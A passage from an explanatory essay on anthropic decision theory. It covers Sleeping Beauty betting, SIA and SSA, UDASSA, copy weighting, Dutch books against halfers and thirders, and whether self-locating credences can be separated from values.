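Someone who drops the first of these has no reason to fear the grenade. Roko drops the second. Dropping the third makes our values look arbitrary, though Dai thought this might be acceptable if human values are already complicated. Another reader pointed out that people would be just as angry about a grenade with an ordinary random trigger, which creates no copies. The anger therefore shows that people care about their chances of survival, which they could do without caring about duplicates in distant galaxies.

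In a discussion with Dai, Bostrom found it plausible to use squared amplitude both for the probability of being a given observer and for the moral importance of that observer's welfare. But he saw a difficulty in extending this to other cases, such as a world without quantum branches that contains two very similar people. Each has a probability of 1/2 of being either one, yet each person's welfare should surely count as 1, not 1/2. He asked whether using one measure for both would require SIA or amount to average utilitarianism. The answer depends on whether the weights in each world must add up to 1. If so, adding a second person halves the first person's weight, as in average utilitarianism and SSA. Otherwise, the second person adds to the total, as in total utilitarianism and SIA.

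Physical size is another candidate. Imagine a computer two atoms thick that runs a simulated mind, and split it into two computers that are each one atom thick. Christiano has argued that nothing morally important happens at the split, so the thick computer must already have counted double. Bostrom's paper reaches a different conclusion about a similar case, in which someone divides a computer's copper wires lengthwise:

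1. Draw an imaginary plane along the middle of each wire.
2. Put a thin insulating sheet where the plane is.
3. Move the two halves far apart.

Bostrom thinks that the second experience begins when insulation is placed between the two halves of the circuit, because drawing an imaginary plane between them changes nothing, and moving them apart once they are insulated changes only their location. Without the insulation, current could flow around a blockage in one half by passing through the other, so the halves couldn't carry out different computations.

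These views lead to different bets. Suppose that on tails, instead of waking Beauty twice, the experimenters run her once on a computer with wires twice as thick. An agent that weights by size pays £2/3 for the coupon, while one that counts separate computations pays £1/2. The size-weighted agent would also pay to move to a thicker computer, even though it would feel no different there.

Bostrom's method can give a fractional number of experiences. If the insulation leaks at random, the two halves are only partly independent, and he suggests there might be, for example, 1.78 experiences. At that value, an agent for whom copies add up would pay 1.78/2.78 of a pound, or about 64 pence. He argues that fractions can also arise without duplication, because a single computer with unreliable parts might produce only 0.85 of an experience.

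### Weighting by description length

The most ambitious measure is UDASSA, which Dai proposed on an email list and Christiano reinvented in 2011. The name combines "universal distribution" and "absolute self-selection assumption". A universal distribution is based on a chosen universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. It gives each possible output a weight that roughly halves with every extra binary digit in the shortest program that produces it. Under the self-selection assumption, the agent reasons as if it were drawn at random from all moments of experience, with probability proportional to these weights.

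People who use UDASSA usually imagine that the program has two parts, one that generates a world and another that picks out an observer in it. Beauty's odds then depend on how many binary digits it takes to specify each of her awakenings. If each awakening on tails takes as many digits as the one on heads, tails has twice the weight of heads and she pays £2/3. If each awakening on tails takes one extra digit to specify which awakening it is, each has half the weight, so heads and tails have equal weight and she pays £1/2. Whether UDASSA gives the same answer as SIA or SSA therefore depends on how the machine locates people.

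Dai later abandoned UDASSA for updateless decision theory, as the wiki article *UDASSA* records. The posts collected in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”* explain why with this case. A mad scientist has uploaded you to a computer, and will support your family if you guess correctly whether a ten-sided die landed on 0. If it did, he makes 90 duplicates of you before you answer. You are then one of 91 copies, and the self-selection assumption gives 0 a probability of 91%. Dai would still answer "no", because that answer gets the family supported in nine of the ten possible results, and the number of copies makes no difference to them.

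One reader thought that 91% could still be the right thing to believe, provided you remember that your family is paid only once. Dai's point still holds, because the decision depends on the weight of the outcomes you care about, not on the 91%. Dai concluded that this weight can express how much you care about those outcomes, and so can differ from person to person. There are also infinitely many universal machines, each with its own distribution, and Dai knew of no reason to treat any one of them as correct.

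Carlsmith shares that worry about UDASSA and adds others. Nobody knows which program is the shortest, so nobody can say what the theory implies even in simple cases. It also gives some people more weight for odd reasons. Suppose a million identical people wake up in numbered rooms and the program finds each one by room number. The number 1 takes one binary digit and the number 10 takes four, so if each digit halves the weight, the person in Room 1 counts eight times as much as the person in Room 10. This weighting seems baseless as a belief about which person you are. Someone could consistently hold it as a value, but Carlsmith compares that to prejudice, since the people's pains and pleasures are equally real.

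*Algorithmic Idealism* uses the theory of description length to work out what an agent should expect to experience next. It concludes that however many Boltzmann brains there are (brains that form by chance from drifting particles), you should never bet on being one.

### When are two instances copies?

If each copy counts in full, an agent can value people without deciding which of them are copies. Any other weighting requires a definition of a copy. Suppose duplicates add nothing, but one of the two people on tails briefly sees one pixel in a slightly different shade. If only exact duplicates count as copies, these are now two different people whose gains add up, and the highest price the agent will pay for the coupon rises from £1/2 to £2/3. The pixel has no effect on their reasoning, so they still both buy or both refuse. Two people's decisions can therefore be linked even when they count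 as separate lives.

Under full non-indexical conditioning, Beauty's credence in tails makes a similar jump, from 1/2 when her awakenings are exact duplicates to nearly 2/3 when they differ in many small details. An agent that gives exact duplicates no extra value bets in much the same way, without assigning a probability to being any particular copy.

Kent argues that such a tiny difference shouldn't matter so much. A brief glitch would hardly change the value of your own life, so N lives with slight glitches should be worth almost the same as N perfect duplicates. If exact copies add little value, near-copies must add little too. The agent then needs a measure of how different two lives are and a rule for how much value they lose as they become more similar. Kent imagines an AI that maximizes the number of different lives. Without such a measure and rule, it would find the life that is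 easiest to run and produce endless trivial variations on it.

If similarity reduces value, however, it can also reduce the value of ordinary lives. Some groups of people are more alike than others, and few would accept that the more similar groups are worth less. Kent suggests treating any two humans alive today as completely different, but points out that this is harder to maintain for worker ants or sheep. The approach may also fail for humans if the population grows large enough. If there is a limit to how different lives can be, a large enough population must contain two that are nearly the same.

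How much an agent should pay for the coupon may also depend on how long the copies stay identical. Dai's simulations stay identical until the universe ends, and a commenter noted that the problem disappears if the copies can diverge. The two people in the incubator are duplicates only while they sit in their rooms. If they later leave and spend their winnings differently, they become two people with different lives, each £(1 − x) richer. Even an agent that gives duplicates no extra value then has a reason to pay £2/3. To justify a price of £1/2, the agent would have to expect them to stay identical for as long as the money matters, or regard the gain as complete when they win it.

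### Infinitely many copies

Neither SIA nor SSA works properly when there are infinitely many observers. If tails creates infinitely many copies, SIA makes Beauty certain of tails. SIA also can't compare two infinite worlds, and SSA can require dividing one infinite number of observers by another. Armstrong says that SIA fails even when only the expected number of observers is infinite. Suppose there is a 1/2 chance of two people, a 1/4 chance of four, a 1/8 chance of eight, and so on. SIA gives each possibility a weight of 1, so the weights add up to infinity and can't be turned into probabilities.

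Armstrong argues that ADT has no built-in problem of this kind. He writes that it works as usual if the agents have bounded utilities or a finite number of options.

A bounded utility can't go above some ceiling or below some floor. If every world is worth between 0 and 1, the policy sum also lies between 0 and 1. For example, an agent might value each extra copy half as much as the one before. One copy then counts for 1 in total, two for 1.5 and three for 1.75, and the total approaches 2 but never exceeds it. This agent pays 60 pence for the coupon if tails creates two copies, and about 67 pence if tails creates infinitely many.

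The ceiling must apply to the whole world, not just to each set of copies, so an agent that adds up the welfare of an unlimited number of different people doesn't qualify. Even if an agent does qualify, its choices may no longer matter. In Bostrom's infinite universe, every possible human experience already occurs infinitely often. The copy weight of each experience is at its limit whatever the agent does, so every policy has the same finite value.

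Armstrong's second condition, a finite number of options, guarantees a best option only if the agent can compare their values. It rules out an infinite list in which each option could be better than the last, but the values may still be impossible to compare. Suppose tails creates infinitely many copies and their gains add up. Buying the coupon then has infinite expected value at both 1 penny and 99 pence, so the agent can't prefer the lower price. If heads also creates infinitely many copies, buying brings an infinite gain in one world and an infinite loss in the other, and the sum is undefined. The method fails in both cases, even though there are only a few options.

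In *Repetition and Value in an Infinite Universe*, Schwitzgebel (2023) argues that this problem extends to almost everything we do, because the universe may well be infinite and almost all our actions have effects that continue forever. If good effects outweigh bad ones in the long run, then giving money to charity and burning it to set fire to a neighbor's house both have infinite value. If neither outweighs the other, the totals are usually undefined. Averaging doesn't help, because a finite difference disappears when divided among infinitely many effects. Believing that the universe is probably finite doesn't help either, because even a 0.01% chance of infinite value has infinite expected value, which outweighs any finite value in the other 99.99%.

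An updateless agent can't dismiss infinite worlds by collecting evidence that the universe is finite, because it keeps using its original prior. Some of the infinite worlds in that prior contain copies of the agent that see the same evidence, which is misleading there, and the agent's policy affects those worlds too.

Schwitzgebel concludes that we shouldn't judge actions by their total effects over the whole life of the universe. We could discount distant effects or ignore them beyond some limit, although he accepts that every such rule has awkward consequences. UDASSA is a discount of this kind. Its weights add up to no more than 1 even when there are infinitely many people, so the total effect stays finite if there is a limit to how much each person can gain or lose. But it gives most of those people almost no weight, as would any other weights with a finite total. If infinitely many copies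 had equal weights greater than zero, the weights would add up to infinity.

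## Can behaviour reveal whether an agent has a prior or a value?

Suppose you watch Beauty buy the tails coupon at any price up to 67 pence and refuse it above that. She may think that tails has a probability of 2/3. Or she may give it 1/2 and care twice as much about a gain when two copies get it. You can't tell which from her price, because it depends only on the product of three factors:

- how likely she thinks tails is, compared with heads
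- the copy weight, or how much more a gain is worth when two copies receive it
- her share of responsibility, or how much of the combined gain she credits to her own choice

Beauty's share on tails is 1 if she is an evidential decision theorist, who credits herself with both copies' purchases, and 1/2 if she is a causal decision theorist, who credits herself only with her own. If the product of the three factors is k, she pays up to k/(1 + k) pounds.

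| Agent | Tails credence ÷ heads credence | Copy weight | Share | Product | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal thirder, copies add up | 2 | 2 | 1/2 | 2 | £0.67 |
| Evidential halfer, copies add up | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | £0.67 |
| Evidential thirder, duplicates add nothing | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | £0.67 |
| Causal halfer, copies add up | 1 | 2 | 1/2 | 1 | £0.50 |
| Causal thirder, duplicates add nothing | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | £0.50 |
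| Evidential halfer, duplicates add nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | £0.50 |
| Evidential thirder, copies add up | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | £0.80 |

An updateless agent pays the same as an evidential halfer with the same copy weight. Even the 80-pence price has more than one explanation, since a causal halfer would also pay it if she thought the coin was four times as likely to land tails as heads.

Halfers and thirders disagree about where the extra weight on tails belongs. Thirders point out that only a third of awakenings follow heads. Zhang (2026), in *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds*, replies that this mistakes a weight for a probability. If a game pays 1 when a fair coin lands heads and 2 when it lands tails, a third of the winnings come from heads, but the coin still lands heads half the time. Zhang treats the second awakening on tails like the larger prize, which adds weight to tails without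 making tails more probable.

Paying Beauty to state her credence doesn't settle the question either. Suppose that each time she wakes, she names a probability p for heads and pays a penalty of (1 − p)² if the coin landed heads or p² if it landed tails. An agent who faces this penalty once does best by naming her real credence, but Beauty faces it twice if the coin landed tails. An evidential halfer therefore names 1/3, which minimizes ½(1 − p)² + ½ × 2p². A causal thirder also names 1/3, and an evidential thirder names 1/5. *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony* (Briggs 2009) uses both bets and measures of inaccuracy to argue that causal decision theorists should be thirders and evidential decision theorists should be halfers.

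### Counting the copies twice

The argument from bets uses Dutch books, which are sets of bets that an agent accepts one at a time, although together they guarantee a loss. Christopher Hitchcock designed one in 2004 against halfers, and Briggs designed another against thirders who are evidential decision theorists. In both, a bookmaker offers Beauty one bet on Sunday and another each time she wakes.

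DiGiovanni (2024), in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, sets out Briggs's payoffs using a small amount ε. The Sunday bet wins $(15 + 2ε) on heads and loses $(15 − ε) on tails. The waking bet loses $(20 − ε) on heads and wins $(5 + ε) on tails. With ε set to $1, the two books look like this:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Hitchcock: Sunday bet | −15 | +15 |
| Hitchcock: waking bet | +10 | −10, twice |
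| Hitchcock: total | −5 | −5 |
| Briggs: Sunday bet | +17 | −14 |
| Briggs: waking bet | −19 | +6, twice |
| Briggs: total | −2 | −2 |

On Sunday everyone gives heads a probability of 1/2, so Hitchcock's first bet is fair and Briggs's has an expected gain of $1.50. The agents differ only about the waking bet:

| Expected value of the waking bet | Hitchcock's | Briggs's |
|---|---|---|
| Causal halfer | 0 | −$6.50 |
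| Causal thirder | −$3.33 | −$2.33 |
| Evidential halfer | −$5.00 | −$3.50 |
| Evidential thirder | −$10.00 | +$1.67 |

The causal halfer is indifferent to Hitchcock's waking bet, and a slightly better price would persuade her to take it. She gives the second awakening too little weight. The evidential thirder gives it too much. She doubles the odds of tails because there are two awakenings, then doubles the winnings on tails for the same reason:

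1/3 × (−$19) + 2/3 × 2 × $6 = $1.67

The causal thirder and the evidential halfer refuse both waking bets. Briggs proved that no Dutch book works against either of them, provided Beauty has the same information every time she wakes. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, restates the proof in one formula. Let Cr(w) be a halfer's credence in world w, N(w) the number of awakenings there and X(w) what one bet pays there. Both agents accept the bet if

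Σ Cr(w) × N(w) × X(w) > 0

The causal thirder includes N(w) in her credence, while the evidential halfer includes it in the payoff because she expects to make the same bet N(w) times. Conitzer remarks that a causal thirder might say the evidential halfer makes two mistakes that cancel out. An evidential halfer could say the same about the causal thirder.

A fair Dutch book can't depend on information that Beauty lacks. For example, a bookmaker could sell a thirder a bet on heads on Sunday and a bet on tails on Monday, at prices that guarantee her a loss of $5. But he must know it is Monday, since otherwise he might sell her the bet on tails twice. If Beauty knows that he offers the bet only on Mondays, she can infer the day from the offer, and she refuses.

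Philosophers still disagree about which pairing of credence and decision theory to choose. Zhang defends the halfer position and rejects causal decision theory for Sleeping Beauty; rejecting it leaves thirders open to a Dutch book. Bradley and Leitgeb argue that credences and betting odds can differ in cases like Sleeping Beauty. Wolfgang Schwarz's 2008 post *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* disagrees with them, but denies that a halfer who falls for a Dutch book is irrational.

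Paul Christiano's calculator bet produces the same double counting even though the number of copies is certain. You think a mathematical statement has a 50% chance of being true, and you check it on a calculator that randomly gives the wrong answer 1% of the time. The calculator displays "true". Someone then offers you a bet that pays you $1 if the statement is true and costs you $1,000 if it is false. The bet is worth taking only if you are more than 99.9% sure.

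Now suppose that the universe is so large that N copies of you face the same question, each with their own calculator, and that you care about their total winnings. If the statement is true, 0.99N of them see "true". If it is false, only 0.01N do. An evidential decision theorist who first updates to 99% calculates

0.99 × 0.99N × $1 − 0.01 × 0.01N × $1,000 ≈ $0.88N

and accepts. The calculator's reliability has counted twice, once in the credence and once in the number of copies who take the bet. If the agent keeps the original 50%, the sum is

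0.5 × 0.99N × $1 − 0.5 × 0.01N × $1,000 = −$4.505N

and the agent refuses. Without updating, the agent would risk up to $99 to win $1, which is what 99% confidence justifies.

An agent that cares only about its own winnings gets the same result by updating. It expects 0.99 × $1 − 0.01 × $1,000 = −$9.01, so it also refuses, and would also risk up to $99. If you saw an agent bet this way, you couldn't tell whether it was an egoist who believed the calculator or an altruist whose credence was still 50%. SSA with the minimal reference class gives the altruist's credence, because in a universe this large somebody sees "true" whether or not the statement is true.

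### Why the same bets keep coming out

Piccione and Rubinstein's theorem, that a causal thirder can always accept the plan that is best in advance, is older than the philosophical debate about Sleeping Beauty. Their main example in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997) is an absentminded driver. The first exit on his highway leads somewhere disastrous (worth 0), the second leads home (worth 4), and if he passes both he spends the night at a motel (worth 1). The exits look the same, and he can't remember whether he has already passed one. His best plan is to leave with probability 1/3 at any exit he reaches, which is worth 4/3 on average.

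Suppose he follows this plan and reaches an exit. He gets to the second exit 2/3 as often as the first, so as a thirder he gives the first a probability of 3/5. As a causal decision theorist, he also takes it as given that he will follow the plan at any other exit. Driving on from the first exit is then worth 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2, and he compares:

- Leaving now: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6
- Driving on: 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6

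Since leaving and driving on have equal value, he has no reason to abandon the plan. A causal halfer would assign probability 2/3 to being at the first exit, value leaving at 1.33 and driving on at 1.67, and abandon the plan. An evidential thirder, who assumes that he does the same thing at both exits, would also abandon it. The only policy the evidential thirder can stick to is leaving with probability 5/9, which is worth about 1.19.

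Piccione and Rubinstein say they have no firm view on whether thirders have the right beliefs, and they find both ways of reasoning at the exit appealing. They also point out an obstacle to inferring the driver's beliefs from his choices. In Leonard Savage's theory of decision, the possible states of the world don't depend on what the agent does, but the driver can be at the second exit only if he drove past the first.

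Conitzer shows when a causal thirder is certain to choose the best plan, not just willing to accept it. He calls a game *additive* if Beauty's actions don't change how often she wakes or what she learns later, and if the effect of each action on the total payout doesn't depend on her other actions. In every additive game, a causal thirder maximizes her ex ante expected payout, but a causal halfer sometimes doesn't.

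His example shows how little one can learn from the bets. Each time Beauty wakes, she presses Left or Right. Left pays L dollars if the coin landed heads and nothing if it landed tails. Right pays $2 on tails and nothing on heads. As L rises, each kind of agent switches from Right to Left at a particular point:

| Agent | Presses Left when L is above |
|---|---|
| Causal halfer | $2 |
| Causal thirder | $4 |
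| Evidential halfer | $4 |
| Evidential thirder | $8 |

The best policy also switches at $4, because always pressing Right earns $4 on tails. An agent that switches at $4 counts each awakening once, but its behaviour doesn't show whether it does so in its credence or in its payoffs.

The same holds for Cooper and colleagues' variant of Newcomb's problem, in which the predictor simulates the agent only if a coin lands tails and is therefore right 75% of the time. If the prize is $1,000,000 and the open box holds $1,000, the expected value in advance is $750,000 for taking only the closed box and $251,000 for taking both, a difference of $499,000.

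A causal thirder gives a probability of 1/3 to being the simulated copy, so taking only the closed box gains her

1/3 × $1,000,000 − 2/3 × $1,000 ≈ $332,667

This is the gain from a single choice. The agent chooses once on heads and twice on tails, or 1.5 times on average, and 1.5 × $332,667 is $499,000. A thirder's credence in each position is the expected number of times she occupies it, divided by the expected number of choices, so multiplying by 1.5 undoes that division. With the smaller prize of $2,500, her causal gain is about $167, and 1.5 times that is the better policy's $250 advantage. A causal halfer expects to lose $125 in that case, and multiplying a loss by a positive number can't make it a gain.

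If the game isn't additive, the causal gain tracks only the effect of small changes in policy. Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that a causal thirder can accept a policy exactly when its ex ante value doesn't slope upward toward any available action. The best policy always passes this test, but so can a policy that is only a local maximum, or a minimum where the slope is zero. This is why a causal thirder can accept even the worst policy in one of Cooper and colleagues' examples.

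Tewolde and colleagues treat two pairings of a decision theory with a rule for self-locating belief as separate standards alongside ex ante optimality. One pairs causal decision theory with a general form of thirding, and the other pairs evidential decision theory with a general form of double halfing. Jessica Taylor linked the causal pairing to updateless decision theory in 2016, arguing that a causal decision theorist who uses SIA can accept every updateless policy in environments where the agent has no memory.

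All these results assume that the world responds to the agent only through exact copies. Cooper and colleagues ask whether a causal decision theorist can also accept the best policy when other things respond to her less directly. In one example, Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma against her twin, Theodora. A drug makes Dorothea choose at random one time in five. Theodora decides twice, with no memory of the other occasion, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea expects Theodora's overall chance of cooperating to match her own. Dorothea's expected utility is 2.9 if she plans to cooperate and 2.1 if she plans to betray.

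To make causal reasoning reach the same answer, Cooper and colleagues let Dorothea suspect that she is part of the process that determines Theodora's choice. For example, she could assign a probability of 1/3 to being herself and 2/3 to being in Theodora's position. She could also assign 1/6 and 5/6, if she believes that her action has a smaller effect when she is in Theodora's position. She should cooperate under either set of beliefs, and under infinitely many others, so an observer who sees her cooperate can't infer how likely she thinks she is to be Dorothea.

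The method works whenever the other parties' behavior changes smoothly with the agent's policy. It can fail when their behavior jumps, as it would if a predictor paid only agents that were certain to cooperate. Cooper and colleagues describe a problem with such a jump in which no reasonable set of self-locating beliefs would let a causal decision theorist accept the best policy. By "reasonable" they mean that the agent gives some credence to being any exact copy that might exist, recognizes that its action there is the copy's action, and gives no credence to being in a situation that can't arise.

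### Where evidence and choices come apart

An evidential halfer avoids double counting only under some conditions. According to DiGiovanni, proving that such an agent follows the best advance policy requires assuming that other agents share its exact evidence if and only if they act as it does, and that it cares about their payoffs as much as its own.

Conitzer's case of the colored rooms violates the first assumption, because Beauty's awakenings differ in an irrelevant detail. One coin toss determines whether her Monday room is white or black. A second determines whether her Tuesday room is grey or the opposite color to Monday's. Before the experiment, a bookmaker sells her a bet for 20 that pays 42 if the Tuesday room is grey. Each time she wakes in a white or black room, he sells her a bet for 24 that pays 33 if the Tuesday room is the opposite color to Monday's.

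| Rooms on Monday and Tuesday | First bet | Bets in the rooms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, grey | +22 | −24 | −2 |
| White, black | −20 | +9 and +9 | −2 |
| Black, white | −20 | +9 and +9 | −2 |
| Black, grey | +22 | −24 | −2 |

Suppose she wakes in a white room. She can rule out the last row and gives each of the others 1/3, whether she is a halfer or a thirder. A causal decision theorist refuses the bet, because it pays 2/3 × 33 = 22 on average and costs 24. An evidential decision theorist reasons that she would do the same in a black room, since nothing important depends on the color. She therefore counts both bets in the two middle rows:

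2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4

She accepts, and she also accepts in a black room, so she is certain to lose 2. She mistakenly counts what she would win in a black room even though she has ruled out the one world where she would bet only in a black room and lose. An agent that compares policies in advance counts all four rows, sees that accepting the room bets loses 3 on average, and refuses them.

An evidential decision theorist could avoid the problem by denying that her choice in a white room is evidence about her choice in a black one. Conitzer finds this implausible. If you saw Kim being kind to someone on her left, you would also expect her to be kind to someone on her right. The problem doesn't depend on memory loss either, since Conitzer gets the same result with two psychological twins, one for each color, who share a bank account and can't communicate.

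DiGiovanni's red-jacket case breaks the assumption in the opposite way, because people share the same evidence but may not act alike. As in Carlsmith's example, if a coin lands heads, one of ten people, picked at random, wears a red jacket, and if it lands tails, all ten do. Each person in red can take a bet that wins $(1 + C) on heads and loses $1 on tails. Before the toss, the expected value to each person of a policy of accepting is ½ × 1/10 × (1 + C) − ½ × 1 dollars, which is negative if C is less than 9.

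You find yourself in a red jacket and, as a halfer with the minimal reference class, keep your credence in heads at 1/2. If you were sure that the others would choose as you do, and you cared about their money, you would count ten losses on tails and accept only if C were more than 9. But people with the same evidence and the same conscious reasoning may still differ in ways they aren't aware of. Suppose, on tails, your accepting raises the number of others you expect to accept by k.

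| Others whose choices go with yours (k) | Evidential halfer accepts if C is above | Evidential thirder accepts if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9 |
| 4.5 | 4.5 | 54 |
| 9 | 9 | 99 |

The halfer follows the best policy only if all the choices are linked, and the thirder does so only if none are. DiGiovanni describes the halfer's error as failing even to count the copies once. An evidential halfer who cares only about her own money makes the same error, because she ignores the other nine losses no matter how closely the choices are linked.

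DiGiovanni thinks such cases are plausible but acknowledges that no peer-reviewed paper has argued for one. Two runs of a program with identical inputs could be an example if each used its own random numbers.

### Bets that could tell them apart

Causal and evidential agents bet differently in the colored rooms, so bets can reveal something about how an agent makes decisions. They also act differently in Conitzer's three-day button game, where a causal agent presses Right and an evidential agent presses Left.

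An agent's credences are harder to infer from how well it does. James Shaw designed a game in which a causal thirder ends up with $200, although pressing the other button every time would have earned $250 on average. Shaw took this as evidence against thirding. Conitzer replied by adding a biased coin to his own button game. With 99% probability, the game goes ahead as before. Otherwise, Beauty gets $100 each time she presses Left and nothing for pressing Right. A causal decision theorist with the correct credences still presses Right every day and earns $99 on average. If she had the probabilities the wrong way round, she would press Left every day and earn $201, about twice as much, even though her credences would be badly wrong.

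An observer can separate a credence from a copy weight by offering a bet that pays only once. Suppose Beauty is an evidential decision theorist who wants to help a charity, and there is exactly one such charity however the coin lands. The researchers will sell the charity a single tails coupon if she agrees every time she wakes. Her copy weight doesn't affect her choice, because nobody receives the gain twice. If she is a halfer, she agrees at prices up to 50 pence, and if she is a thirder, up to 67 pence. The bet therefore separates a halfer who counts every copy's gain from a thirder who gives duplicate gains no extra value, although both would pay up to 67 pence for the original coupon.

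The test is less informative for a causal decision theorist. Suppose the price is 60 pence and she is a thirder. If she expects to agree at her other awakening, agreeing now gains the charity 2/3 × 40 − 1/3 × 60, or about 7 pence. If she expects to refuse there, agreeing now gains the charity nothing on tails and costs it 60 pence on heads. She can therefore settle on either agreeing or refusing.

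Even with an evidential decision theorist, the test assumes that a pound for the charity is worth the same to her on heads and on tails. An updateless agent could see no added value in duplicates but count everything twice as much in a world where it wakes twice. This agent would give tails a probability of 1/2 and pay 67 pence for both coupons, like the evidential thirder. Its values are strange, but no bet on the coin can rule them out. If you double an agent's probability for one world and halve every difference in utility within that world, the agent ranks all its policies as before.

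An observer therefore has to know something about an agent's values before inferring its beliefs from its bets. Conitzer considers fixing the values in advance by imagining a myopic Beauty, who cares only about the next few moments and receives her winnings at once, in chocolate. She doesn't care what her other selves win or choose. If her game is additive, her bets should match her credences, so a thirder would give up twice as much chocolate to win a piece on tails as to win one on heads. But Conitzer doubts that we can learn much more about the right credence from such a restricted example than from the original puzzle, in which Beauty makes no decision.

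## Do self-locating beliefs do anything that values cannot?

Bets alone can't separate a self-locating credence from a copy weight. In *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, DiGiovanni rejects "pragmatism about anthropics", the assumption behind concluding from this that only the bets matter and that the credence is an optional way of describing them. A pragmatist in this sense accepts a rule for updating only if agents use it to choose actions and those actions meet some practical standard, such as avoiding Dutch books, and counts nothing else in the rule's favor.

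DiGiovanni asks whether we would give up on reasonable belief if life consisted of a single decision. Nobody could exploit us through a series of bets, and there would be no long run in which good credences led to better results, yet some beliefs would still seem better than others. He thinks an agent should use principles it finds plausible to work out what it expects the world to be like, and then act on those expectations.

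### Should a belief depend on what you value?

Causal decision theorists avoid the standard Dutch books by being thirders, and evidential decision theorists avoid them by being halfers. Suppose Beauty picks her credence to avoid these Dutch books. A lecture on Newcomb's problem that converted her from causal to evidential decision theory could then move her credence in heads from 1/3 to 1/2, although the lecture had nothing to do with the coin. Becoming more selfish could move it too, because an evidential halfer's bets are best as judged in advance only if she cares about her other awakening's money as much as her own. DiGiovanni can't think of any other subject on which beliefs ought to follow values.

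He quotes Carlsmith, who was surprised that people adjust their views about what is true in order to bet a certain way, when they could simply bet that way. For example, an evidential halfer can bet at thirder odds and still leave the room as confident of seeing heads as after any other toss. Carlsmith adds that someone who wonders whether the universe contains countless copies of them seems to be asking what exists, which is a different question from which possibilities matter most to them, just as believing that a dog exists is different from loving it. In his thesis, Carlsmith defends SIA as the better account of the evidence and says we should consider accepting even the presumptuous philosopher's conclusion.

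A reader of one of Armstrong's early posts made a similar point with chocolate. If a coin lands heads, the only person who ever lives is M, on Monday. If it lands tails, a second person, T, also lives, on Tuesday. M knows that it is Monday and gives T's existence a probability of 1/2. If she values T as much as herself, she will give up one cube of chocolate to guarantee T two cubes if T exists. If she is selfish, she won't give up any, however many T would get. But her selfishness doesn't reduce the probability that T exists from 1/2 to zero, so the rate at which she would trade her chocolate for T's isn't a probability.

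Armstrong can agree, because in ADT the coin keeps its probability of 1/2 whatever M cares about, and only the price she will pay for the coupon changes. So the objection works against anyone who reads a coupon price as a credence in tails, but not against someone who keeps the prior over worlds and translates only the self-locating prior into values. An agent who doesn't know which copy she is may still have something further to be right or wrong about.

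### What would make a self-locating credence correct?

Armstrong thinks the usual arguments for having definite probabilities fail here. Long-run frequencies depend on whether you count awakenings or experiments, and so does calibration. A well-calibrated person who says "1/2" expects to be wrong half the time, which could mean in half of her estimates or in half of the experiments. The answer also depends on the order of reasoning. Someone who first weighs the possible worlds and then asks who she is in each gets 1/2, while someone who starts with who she is gets 1/3.

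Cox's theorem and Dutch book arguments are more general, but they don't help either. Cox's theorem derives the rules of probability from a few conditions on consistent reasoning, and Dutch book arguments defend the same rules by pointing to the betting losses of people who break them. Both restrict how an agent combines and revises its credences, but they allow different starting credences, including those given by SSA and SIA. Hitchcock's and Briggs's Dutch books seem to go further only because they assume something about how much Beauty, at each awakening, cares about her other awakenings.

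Armstrong doesn't trust our intuitions about personal identity when people can be duplicated. A sense of identity helped our ancestors plan ahead, and it stops us from jumping out of a window because we expect to be the ones who hit the ground. But nobody was duplicated during human evolution, so we have no reason to expect our intuitions about duplication to be good. Duplication makes even "I expect to see heads" ambiguous, because it could mean that I will see heads or that someone exactly like me will.

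Christiano goes further, arguing that the standard reasons for updating are about which bets to accept, or about how many observers in each world would have your evidence. He says that an evidential agent that cares about all its copies should avoid double counting by treating updating as a description of part of its utility calculation, rather than as a change in the beliefs that go into it. Christiano does let considerations such as simplicity shape the prior, and DiGiovanni asks why they can't also favor one update rule over another.

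DiGiovanni then derives an update rule without mentioning bets. Let N be the number of observers in world w, and n the number of them who observe x. Then

P(I observe x | w) = P(I exist | w) × n/N

The fraction n/N treats you as equally likely to be any of the observers. The other factor is the probability that you would exist at all. If you were certain to exist in any world with suitable conditions, this factor equals 1, and the result is SSA with every observer in the reference class. If your chance of existing was proportional to the number of observers, N cancels out and the result is SIA. In the red-jacket case, both worlds contain ten people, so SSA and SIA both give heads a probability of 1/11. In Beauty's case, n/N is 1 on both heads and tails, so the difference between 1/2 and 1/3 comes entirely from how likely she was to exist.

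One reader objected that the derivation assumes I was equally likely to be each observer, when perhaps I could only ever have been the person I am. DiGiovanni grants that this view, which leads to the minimal reference class, has some merit. He claims only that it is also plausible to think of "I" as a first-person perspective that might have been anyone's. Someone who thinks this way has a reason to update that doesn't depend on her values. But she still has to choose between SSA and SIA by deciding how likely she was to exist, and it is hard to see how she could determine that.

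Emily Adlam's *Against Self-Location* argues that rationality never requires a particular credence when uncertainty is *purely* self-locating. If you wake without an alarm and don't know the time, your uncertainty is about the world, because a physical process determined how long you slept, and an outsider could assign the same probabilities. Uncertainty is purely self-locating if, for example, someone replaces you with two duplicates and dyes one's hair blue and the other's green. Before looking in a mirror, each duplicate can know every physical fact about the situation and still not know her own hair color. No physical process determined which duplicate she would be, so her credence has no process to describe.

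Her practical argument is that a goal fixes these credences completely. If the duplicates want to maximize a weighted sum of their winnings, with weight c₁ on the first duplicate's and c₂ on the second's, they should bet as though the probability of being the first were c₁/(c₁ + c₂). A goal doesn't determine how often a coin lands heads, which you still have to learn by examining the coin. She therefore calls a pure self-locating credence a "caring measure", a term from the philosopher Hilary Greaves. Any weights will do as long as none is negative, since negative weights lead to certain losses.

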